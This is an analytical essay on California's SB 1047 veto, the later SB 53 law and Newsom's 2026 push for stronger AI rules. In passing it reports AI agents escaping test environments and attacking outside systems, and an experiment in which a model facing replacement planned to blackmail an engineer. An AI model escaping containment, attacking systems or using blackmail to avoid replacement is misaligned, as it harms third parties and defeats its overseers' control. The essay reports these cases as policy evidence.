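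Mowshowitz replied that the danger came from general capability, because people can quickly adapt a very capable general model to almost any purpose. He therefore thought the law should target the most advanced models and require their developers to check them before release. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, added that exempting cheaper models kept the field open to start-ups and small businesses.

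Going by "actual risks" also has a practical problem. SB 1047 required protection against theft and a working shutdown before training began, when nobody can yet measure what a model can do. A developer does know its training budget by then, so size was a reasonable way to decide who had to take precautions early, even if it was likely to become a worse guide as small models improved. That would be a good reason to add a second test for dangerous small models, but it is a weaker reason to reject the rules for large ones. Michael Cohen, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked why Newsom couldn't start with large models and extend the law later.

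Newsom argued that a law limited to large models could give the public "a false sense of security". This could happen, particularly if legislators decided they had dealt with AI and moved on, but the effect would have to be large to outweigh the bill's benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest models carry 60% of the risk of catastrophe and smaller ones 40%, and that the bill removes a quarter of the risk from the largest. The total risk falls from 100 to 85. Complacency would cancel out that gain only if it raised the risk from smaller models from 40 to 55, an increase of more than a third. Newsom offered no evidence that people would relax that much, and the veto left large models, like smaller ones, without the bill's safeguards.

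### Risky uses and harmless ones

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", he wrote, as long as a large system performed them. Press coverage of the veto gave the examples of small models that sometimes help run electrical grids and large ones that answer customers' questions.

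Newsom's phrase "basic functions" is misleading. A shoe shop that used a large model to answer customers would have had no developer's duties under the bill. The company that trained the model would have had to test it for critical harms whether or not a shoe shop used it. Mowshowitz overstated this point when he wrote that a developer would be "in the clear" after release, because the bill also required yearly audits and reviews, and reports of safety incidents. But none of these duties depended on how harmless a customer's use was.

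Supporters also answered that other laws could deal with other risks (Kohler and Klaus, 2024, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*). Newsom had just signed 17 AI bills within a month, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024). One set rules for health insurers that use AI when reviewing patients' care, and another required some health care providers to tell patients when AI had written a message to them. These laws cover sensitive data and important decisions, and they would not have conflicted with SB 1047.

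Rules about how AI is used are less helpful against the disasters SB 1047 targeted. One of Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources, a supporter of the bill, charitably read Newsom as wanting to regulate applications. If a company adapted an OpenAI model to do paralegal work, that company would be responsible for most of the safety precautions. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, replied that if al-Qaeda adapted a Meta model for terrorism, the duties would fall on al-Qaeda, which was unlikely to comply with California regulations. Jeremy Howard's proposal to regulate only deployment had the same gap.

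Mowshowitz also expected Newsom's alternative, use-based rules, to be more burdensome. He thought they would apply to anyone who used AI, including the small businesses and academics whom SB 1047 exempted, and that the list of banned or required practices would keep growing. Dean Ball, a prominent opponent of the bill who welcomed the veto, shared this worry. He pointed out that one of Newsom's executive orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

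### Waiting for evidence

Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, but it presumably means measuring how quickly models are gaining abilities and working out which dangers are likely to come next. He contrasted the bill with the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute and with risk studies his own agencies were carrying out.

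Senator Scott Wiener's office called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because some of the leading minds in AI had helped write it. This is a poor answer, because experts can write a law without having much evidence. Nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so nobody had tested what such a model could do.

SB 1047's test records, audits and incident reports would have provided some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Mowshowitz asked why a governor who wanted to restrict dangerous uses did not want to find out what models could do. Without such a law, the state's researchers would depend largely on what companies chose to share.

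Newsom's demand for evidence also partly conflicts with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. The most convincing evidence that AI can help cause mass casualties would be an attack in which it did. Anyone who wants to act before then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory tests and the growth of related abilities. Newsom might have accepted such evidence, but he didn't say how much would be enough.

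He had a stronger case when he asked for a law that could keep pace with the technology, although the bill was more flexible than his message implied. Both the standard of reasonable care and the computing threshold could have changed over time. The cost threshold was rigid, and it was included mainly to reassure small developers.

### Too little and too much at once

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms can be consistent. If a city used floor area to decide which restaurants to inspect, it would check a huge sandwich shop and miss a tiny sushi bar. A resident could fairly complain that the rule covered both too much and too little, because floor area is a bad guide to the risk of food poisoning.

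Newsom's veto message makes sense if training cost is an equally bad guide to every kind of danger. It is probably a bad guide for a model that decides insurance claims, since a small model can treat patients as unfairly as a large one. But a model's general ability matters a great deal to whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and in 2024 the models that cost the most to train were usually the most able. The weakest part of Newsom's reasoning is that he accepted that catastrophic risks were serious, then judged the bill mostly by a standard better suited to everyday harms.

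Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest models, but many of its supporters didn't believe he meant it. Opponents had spent months demanding that the state leave small developers alone, and Alexander doubted that anyone wanted to reject SB 1047 for regulating small models too little. Piper thought Newsom would have vetoed a broader bill too. Mowshowitz looked for anyone who thought the explanation was sincere and found only Ball, who thought part of it was. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just objected that the bill didn't cover smaller models.

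Wiener's more telling complaint was about timing. He said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill, and told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was in the legislature. Newsom did sometimes negotiate over bills he disliked. The weekend he vetoed SB 1047, he also vetoed a bill on driverless trucks. He said he had offered amendments to that bill but the other side had not accepted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). If his main concern about SB 1047 had been that it didn't cover small models, he could have asked for that change.

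Newsom's objection about size may still have been sincere. He could have thought training cost a poor measure of risk even if other reasons for the veto mattered more to him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly accepted Newsom's explanation and welcomed his agreement that the industry needed rules. Mowshowitz considered Clark's response good diplomacy. In September 2026 Newsom asked state agencies to draft proposals that included a kill switch, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

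### What the message shows about trust

In his veto message, Newsom did not criticize the officials who would have enforced the law. He described the Board of Frontier Models in one neutral sentence and did not mention the Attorney General. In terms of the weighing rule in the first section, he argued that the bill would remove too little risk (a low r) and might hold back innovation (a high C). He did not raise the fear, which Andrew Ng and some free-market groups had expressed, that officials would abuse their powers (a).

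This is weak evidence that he trusted the regulators, because a governor rarely tells the public that state officials are incompetent or dishonest. Newsom would also have appointed five of the Board's nine members.

The work Newsom gave state officials is better evidence of how much he trusted regulators. On the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which required the Office of Emergency Services to assess how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. According to the California Governor's Office, the agency was already studying risks to energy infrastructure with the companies that build the most advanced models, and would study water next and then communications. OpenAI had argued that this kind of expertise belonged in the federal government. Newsom evidently thought a state agency could do some of the work, though studying a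 risk with a company's help requires less power and skill than suing the company.

Newsom's view of the companies is less clear. He did not vouch for them, and his call for enforceable penalties suggests that he didn't expect all of them to behave well. But the veto left the largest developers' voluntary promises in place for the time being. Someone who thought those promises worthless and a catastrophe close would have considered the delay very dangerous. Newsom must therefore have trusted the companies somewhat, expected the worst dangers to be further off, or thought the bill would do little about either problem. He never gave a probability of catastrophe, so we can't tell which.

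If Newsom's veto message gave his real reasons, objections to the bill's design explain the veto better than distrust of regulators or low estimates of the risk.

### The advisers

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help the state develop "workable guardrails" for AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, who ran Berkeley's college of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their work was to include an analysis of AI's trajectory, which he said SB 1047 lacked. The California Governor's Office (2025) released their final report the following June.

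Li was the controversial choice. She had written the best-known essay against the bill, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Teri Olle, whose group had sponsored the bill, told Politico that it was "ironic" to have outspoken critics of the bill design safeguards, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li replied that the state needed people who were building AI, and that if a start-up gave her a conflict of interest, the leaders of large technology companies had one too (White and Korte, 2024, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*).

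Li was right that excluding everyone with a stake in AI would exclude much of the expertise, but she did not address the group's balance in her reply. Newsom named none of the prominent scientists who had supported SB 1047, although one of them, Stuart Russell, worked at Berkeley. Two advisers who had disagreed about the bill would have been harder to dismiss.

However, the appointments were not simply a reward for opposing SB 1047. Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI had already set up a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley, and both Li and Chayes described their new work as continuing it. In their statements that day, Li stressed scientific evidence and Chayes a "robust innovation economy", while Cuéllar spoke of "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment". Nine days later, Kohler and Klaus, who worked at Cuéllar's institution, wrote that companies should not have complete discretion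 over safety and that future laws should keep SB 1047's "trust but verify" approach. They were writing for themselves, so their position isn't evidence of what Cuéllar thought, but it makes it harder to assume that Newsom had picked a group hostile to regulation.

### What Newsom said before the veto

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill at Dreamforce, a San Francisco conference run by the software company Salesforce. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, interviewed him on stage. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) quotes him worrying about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". The *Open Letter* asking him to veto the bill had also used the phrase "chilling effect", but the phrase is common and he may not have taken it from there.

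He also worried about competition. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He thought people had probably exaggerated how much this one bill would disrupt the industry overnight if he signed it, but he feared the effect of signing several wrong bills over a few years. He distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks and added, "I can't solve for everything."

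Newsom did not mention the open-source community in his veto message. He kept a brief warning about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but his main argument was now that the bill neglected small models. The two concerns conflict, because extending the rules to small models would have covered many more open-source developers and made a chilling effect more likely. This change in his argument is the best reason to doubt that the message fully explains his thinking.

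Newsom may have adjusted his argument to his audience both times. TechCrunch suspected that he was tailoring his remarks to a room full of technology workers in September. His veto message addressed senators who had just passed the bill 30–9 and were more likely to respect a demand for better regulation than a defence of the industry's lead.

Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks also resembles one in a letter that eight House Democrats sent him in August. Roll Call reported their complaint that the bill dealt with "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation. They called methods for managing AI risks "still in their infancy", and Newsom's message describes the technology as "still in its infancy". He or his staff had probably read the letter, but the similar wording doesn't prove that the letter changed his mind.

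Mowshowitz used financial markets to test the fear of a chilling effect. After the Dreamforce remarks, the chance that Newsom would sign fell from 46% to 20% on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The shares of large technology companies did not move substantially that day, or on the first trading day after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that the bill posed no substantial threat to the wider industry, since such a threat should have affected the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry.

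This test can detect only large effects. If investors had expected the law to cut Nvidia's value by 2%, a fall of 26 percentage points in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by about 0.5%. Nvidia's price often moves more than that in a day for no obvious reason. The result is evidence against predictions that SB 1047 would devastate American AI, but it doesn't count against a modest effect on open-source developers, most of whom have no publicly traded shares.

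### Pressure on the governor

Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He also described standing backstage at the conference while two AI leaders argued over whether he should sign.

Many people lobbied Newsom before he decided. Lofgren wrote to him and personally lobbied state legislators, according to White and Korte. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom's. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on this bill and dozens of other issues. Ron Conway was one of several technology donors who had helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall vote. The Los Angeles Times counted more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given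 over $100,000. Among the bill's supporters, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry urged Newsom in a letter to sign it, saying they wanted to believe he would stand up "for everyone's wellbeing, not just for a few Silicon Valley giants".

Many critics inferred a motive from these facts. The table separates what Newsom and others publicly said or did from what observers concluded.

| Possible motive | On the record | What observers inferred |
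|---|---|---|
| Keeping California's lead in AI | Newsom said he wanted this, and cited the state's 32 leading AI companies in his message | Fear for the state's tax revenue made a veto likely |
| Helping party allies | Pelosi and eight other House Democrats opposed the bill | They changed his mind |
| Pleasing donors and lobbyists | Donors helped him in 2021, and companies lobbied in 2024 | He vetoed the bill to please them |
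| Running for president | Nothing in his remarks on the bill | He was afraid of losing technology donors |

The last inference has the least support. White and Korte's source for it was Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener. It is plausible, since a governor with national ambitions needs wealthy supporters, but those ambitions could also have led him to sign the bill, which did well in most polls. Ball also guessed that Newsom had timed the veto to coincide with a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice.

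The claim about donors is stronger, but it doesn't explain Newsom's other decisions that year. He signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children, which the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed. He was also enthusiastic about technology before the fight over SB 1047, and in 2013 he wrote a book about using it to reinvent government. Donors may have backed him because he already agreed with them. His spokesperson, Bob Salladay, said the governor rejected "the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry".

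Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested a less dramatic explanation to KQED. Many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and with so many in the industry calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked safer. Kousser was also speculating, but his explanation fits Newsom's remark about the last person on the call. If he is right, Newsom's trust in particular experts may have mattered more to the veto than his opinion of the Attorney General, because a governor who cannot judge the technical arguments himself has to decide which experts to believe.

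## What the same actors did after the veto

Most of the people and organisations that fought over SB 1047 had to take a position on AI safety again within two years. In 2025 Wiener proposed a law that gave state officials much less power, which should have won over people who feared those officials if trust in regulators had decided positions in 2024. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems, and the evidence of danger changed quickly. The break-ins should have mattered more if positions had depended on risk estimates.

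### The report from Newsom's advisers

The three academics whom Newsom appointed on the day of the veto published their findings on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Government would draw on the companies' expertise, because they know most about their own models, but would also require them to publish their safety practices and let outsiders check those practices.

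They favoured four checks: outside evaluations, whistleblower protection, public disclosure and a system for reporting incidents. SB 1047 had contained versions of all four. Kohler and Klaus had used the same slogan to describe SB 1047 in October 2024, and Klaus was one of the new report's writers.

Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, but some of their conclusions were in tension with the veto. Newsom had asked for empirical evidence, while they wrote that evidence should include simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons, "not only observed harms". They noted that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, but thought California should prepare for it because early choices about a technology are hard to undo. They also called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". They were closer to Newsom in wanting lawmakers to be able to replace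 a measure such as computing power altogether, which SB 1047 did not allow regulators to do.

The report's contributors came from both sides of the 2024 fight. Fei-Fei Li was one of its three leaders. Joseph Gonzalez and Ion Stoica, who were among the first to sign the open letter asking for a veto, served as a senior adviser and a reviewer. Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had backed the bill, also reviewed the draft. The reviewers did not necessarily endorse the report, but Li put her name to outside evaluation and incident reporting less than a year after her essay against SB 1047. That essay had objected mainly to the shutdown duty and to liability for other people's misuse, and neither is among the report's eight principles. She seems to have objected consistently to particular clauses, which favours the explanation based on the bill's design.

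### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener worked parts of the report into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 computing operations but replaced its $100 million training-cost test with one based on company revenue. Any company that trains a model above the threshold has some basic duties, but most of the law applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

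These large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks that closely resembles SB 1047's safety and security protocol. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. All developers above the computing threshold must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger.

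The law does not require companies to be able to shut a model down or to hire auditors, and it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. It also drops SB 1047's provisions on damages. Its whistleblower rules protect only employees who work on the risk of serious incidents, so they don't cover an outside tester who finds a problem. The law keeps CalCompute almost intact.

Some of the cuts to SB 53 came late. In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes Wiener accepted to meet opponents' concerns. Earlier versions had required audits from 2030, allowed fines of up to $10 million, and let the Attorney General change which developers the law covered. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature, and there is no Board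 of Frontier Models.

The Attorney General still enforces the law, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047's fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat, whereas SB 53 can make a large developer liable for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework.

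Wiener made much the same case for SB 53 as he had for SB 1047. A press release on the California Senate website presented the new bill as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law. But without audits, the law relied heavily on companies to report honestly and included little verification. A company that exaggerated its safety tests would be breaking the law, but someone would first have to notice, and the company's own employees were best placed to do so.

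### Who changed position

The committee's register from September 2025, the hearing that month and the vote make it possible to compare many of the same actors a year apart:

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Supported |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed | Not on the register |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer and Communications Industry Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
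| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |
| Oakland Privacy | Supported if amended | Supported |
| Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action | Sponsored | Sponsored |
| Assembly member Jacqui Irwin | Voted no | Voted yes in committee |

Anthropic moved furthest among the companies. In 2024 it had told Newsom only that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but now it asked the legislature to pass SB 53 and sent a representative to the hearing. In a letter printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and many competitors already did. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This argument applies even to careful companies, but a company that already met the requirements might also make it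 because it wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 helps clarify its earlier objections. In 2024 it asked Wiener to limit enforcement before any harm occurred, yet SB 53 allows fines before harm. But companies now write the plans by which the state judges them. Anthropic seems to have objected much more to officials deciding what counted as a good precaution than to officials punishing companies for breaking their own commitments. This could reflect distrust of regulators, or its stated view in 2024 that nobody yet knew enough to write detailed rules.

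The silence of OpenAI, Google and Meta is harder to interpret. None of them had appeared on the June 2024 register, but all three opposed SB 1047 by the end of that August. This time, however, the register dated from the last days of the session. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position. He said he couldn't speak for them. They may have found the bill acceptable, or been content to let their trade associations object for them.

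The associations thanked Wiener for his amendments but asked for more, including 60 days to correct violations before a penalty. They also argued that the law should cover small companies, because they too can build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They described this as consistent with their position on SB 1047, but the poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted in 2024 had warned voters about huge fines for small start-ups. Still, the associations were right that Newsom's advisers had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, and that Wiener had used one anyway.

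One of their objections was that the Office of Emergency Services might be unable to keep companies' confidential risk summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". Few of the 2024 letters had named an agency and a specific way it might fail. But fear of powerful regulators can't have been their only reason for opposition, because their other requests concerned costs, trade secrets and legal exposure, and they remained opposed after Wiener had removed the audits and the Attorney General's power to make rules.

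Most of the wider business coalition did not return to oppose SB 53. Only nine organisations opposed it outright or unless amended, compared with 21 on the equivalent register for SB 1047. The land title companies, petrol stations and makers of roadwork barriers were no longer listed. If these groups had opposed SB 1047 because they disliked new state rules on principle, some of them would probably have objected again. Their absence makes it more likely that they had opposed SB 1047 as a favour to allies.

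Open-source organisations also registered no position on SB 53. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for changes to SB 1047, and the AI Alliance had asked Newsom to veto it. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so developers who publish a model's weights don't face the special damages that SB 1047 would have created if a stranger misuses a copy. The trade associations still wanted the text to specify that a developer's duties end once an unrelated party has substantially modified the model. SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to consult the open-source community when recommending new thresholds, a much smaller role than the seat the community would have had on SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models.

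Resistance in the legislature almost disappeared. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37–0. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) records a 12–1 committee vote in September, with Irwin voting yes. She didn't speak at the hearing, so we can't tell whether the lack of a state board, the lower costs or the governor's evident approval changed her vote.

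One of Newsom's main reasons for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models and could miss small, specialised ones. SB 53 would also miss a small model trained on data about viruses, because training it would take far fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53's strongest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Newsom signed it anyway, so his objection about size was not enough on its own to make him reject a bill. His advisers may have persuaded him that some threshold was unavoidable, or a cheaper law that gave the state fewer powers may have worried him less.

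These changes fit the trust explanation, since support grew when Wiener reduced the role of state officials. But he also reduced the cost of complying with the law, which could also explain the added support, as with his August 2024 amendments. New evidence of danger may also have made a modest law easier to support. The committee's staff cited an experiment in which an Anthropic model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model then produced a plan to blackmail the engineer.

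### The law after a year

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 assessment of SB 53 by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected, so California makes companies disclose information that can guide better laws later. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

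Singer and colleagues don't present the law as finished or sufficient. Important questions about implementing it remain open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want California to develop more outside evaluators, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and respond to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. These are large gaps for an approach that depends on verification, because without capable evaluators and informative reports the state has little choice but to take the companies' word.

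The field is small, and several of the people involved have since changed jobs within it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 report and helped write the 2026 one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, advised on the Carnegie report and has moved to OpenAI. Another co-author, Michael Chen, went to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. They finished their work on the report before moving, and each employer needs people who understand the law, but the moves would not reassure someone who already fears that companies will capture their regulators.

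### The break-ins and Newsom's September order

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' websites and systems. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans", and Kuang reports that former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

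SB 53 probably did not require companies to report most of these break-ins, because an agent that hacks a company and hurts nobody would usually fall outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

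In 2025, Wiener narrowed the list of incidents companies must report to satisfy opponents. SB 1047 might have required companies to report some of the 2026 break-ins even if nobody was hurt, as long as the break-ins demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

On 18 September Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services to recommend stronger laws by 16 November. According to Kuang, he wanted proposals for outside evaluation of models, independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, and a wider definition of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked how the state could require a kill switch, reviving an idea he had vetoed two years earlier. The order did not impose one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* pointed out.

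He had recently signed two laws that would help carry out such checks. SB 813 set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 created a state registry of AI auditors. The order directed agencies to implement both laws faster.

Newsom also chose new advisers. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter, and three professors, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. None of the 2025 report's three leaders was among them. The new advisers considered proposals that included placing independent inspectors inside AI companies, which is much closer supervision than SB 1047's annual audit.

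### Recommendations that went beyond SB 1047

Newsom released the recommendations in Washington on 18 November. They are summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), and on most points they would give the state more power than the bill he rejected:

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, current law | November 2026 recommendations |
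|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | Developers, subject to reasonable care | Developers | The state |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | None required | Testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement | Developers must be able to do it, and the state could order it in an emergency |
| AI that designs its successors | No specific rule | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | The state could cap its development and use |
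| Companies covered | Those training models above the computing and cost thresholds | Those above the computing threshold, with most duties for the largest | All AI companies, for the baseline standards |

The proposed shutdown power is the clearest reversal. SB 1047 would have required the Attorney General to ask a judge to order a shutdown, whereas Newsom's officials wanted the state to be able to order one itself, immediately. Even that power would not affect downloaded copies of open-weight models.

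Under the proposal to cap recursive self-improvement, the state would hold the power in reserve until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a grassroots campaign's web page, quotes the state's full report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want a cap at once because they think it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. Wiener and Newsom had much the same disagreement about evidence in 2024, but Newsom's administration now wants the power ready before the evidence arrives.

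Safety advocates welcomed the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor in January, called them a starting point and promised to put independent verification and "real shutdown authority" into law. The industry leaders who endorsed Amodei's slowdown had also moved a long way from the arguments of 2024, when much of the industry warned that even a few state rules would drive innovation out of California, though a company could support a general slowdown and still oppose letting the state decide its timing.

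Newsom has not called a special session, which would let legislators pass the recommendations before he leaves office. In late November he said, "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," and Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that legislative leaders had made no public commitment. On 1 December he said he would instead issue another executive order the following week, so agencies could start preparing for the laws he expected. In *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026), Wolffe thought Becerra was more likely to call a session because a new legislature takes office on 7 December. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, but he didn't name them. Two senators have made related proposals, Josh Becker to regulate the pace of AI development and Jerry McNerney to set safety standards and make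 evaluations compulsory.

### Wiener's election

In November 2026 San Francisco elected Wiener to the seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi had held, so he will not be in Sacramento to vote on any of this. Pelosi had helped to defeat his bill two years earlier. A political group that Anthropic had funded backed his campaign.

Anthropic had never asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, so paying a group that supported Wiener, the bill's author, was a notable change. The payment is better evidence of commitment than a letter, which costs almost nothing, but it doesn't show what Anthropic was committed to. The company may have wanted strong safety laws, or national rules that matched its existing practices and imposed the same costs on its competitors. The election result is even weaker evidence of support for SB 1047, since people choose a member of Congress for many reasons and Wiener had a long record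 on other issues.

OpenAI, Zoe Lofgren and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all opposed SB 1047 and said in 2024 that AI safety was a job for the federal government. If Wiener proposes similar duties in Congress after his move to Washington, they will no longer be able to object that he is legislating at the state level.

### Why Newsom changed his mind

The simplest explanation for Newsom's change is that the evidence of danger changed. At the Dreamforce conference in 2024, he had distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and attacks by AI agents on real companies are a demonstrable risk. He ordered the new proposals within weeks of learning about the incidents, which fits this explanation. So does the plan to hold a cap on self-improving AI in reserve, since the state would use it only when the danger reached a certain level.

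But the break-ins were also failures by the companies, which had not kept their agents inside the tests. The recommendations reflect those failures. Newsom's officials proposed that the state set the standards, "not companies themselves", and that outsiders check the work throughout. If he had been responding only to a greater danger, Newsom could have made companies write stricter plans or report incidents sooner. He accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Newsom had himself largely left regulation to the companies in 2024, and SB 53 still let them write their own safety plans.

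His decision alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, because under the weighing rule from the first section either one could lead to the same choice. Suppose again that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that the drawbacks of outside checks, including the risk that officials misuse them, add up to 1 unit. A governor puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks companies are careful, so he expects the checks to remove only 5% of the risk. The benefit is 0.5 and he rejects them. If new evidence raises his estimate of the danger to 4%, the benefit rises to 2 and he accepts them, without thinking any worse of the companies. If his estimate stays at 1% but he loses faith in the companies and expects the checks to remove 20% of the risk, the benefit is also 2.

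An escaped agent probably changes both numbers, because it shows what the model can do and how poorly its developer contained it. The timing of Newsom's shift suggests more about his response to danger, while the content of his proposals is stronger evidence that he had lost confidence in self-policing. He is also unlikely to have strongly distrusted state regulators in 2024, since he now proposed giving them more power than SB 1047 would have. He would not use that power himself, because his term ends in January.

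Political ambition could also explain the change. Kuang describes Newsom as a likely 2028 presidential candidate and attributes his new position to growing public alarm. Newsom released the recommendations in Washington, attacked Trump in the announcement and asked Congress to adopt California's framework. On 1 December he was irritated when asked whether he was trying to influence Becerra's administration, and answered that he was doing his job.

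Some critics had attributed the 2024 veto to the same ambition, saying that Newsom was afraid of losing technology donors. If ambition explains both the veto and its reversal, his incentives must have changed, and growing public attention may be why. Most polls in 2024 showed support for SB 1047, but many voters had no firm opinion about it, so a veto was unlikely to hurt him much politically. By late 2026 the hackings were national news. Newsom's behaviour is consistent with following public alarm, but also with having become frightened of the technology or disillusioned with the people building it.
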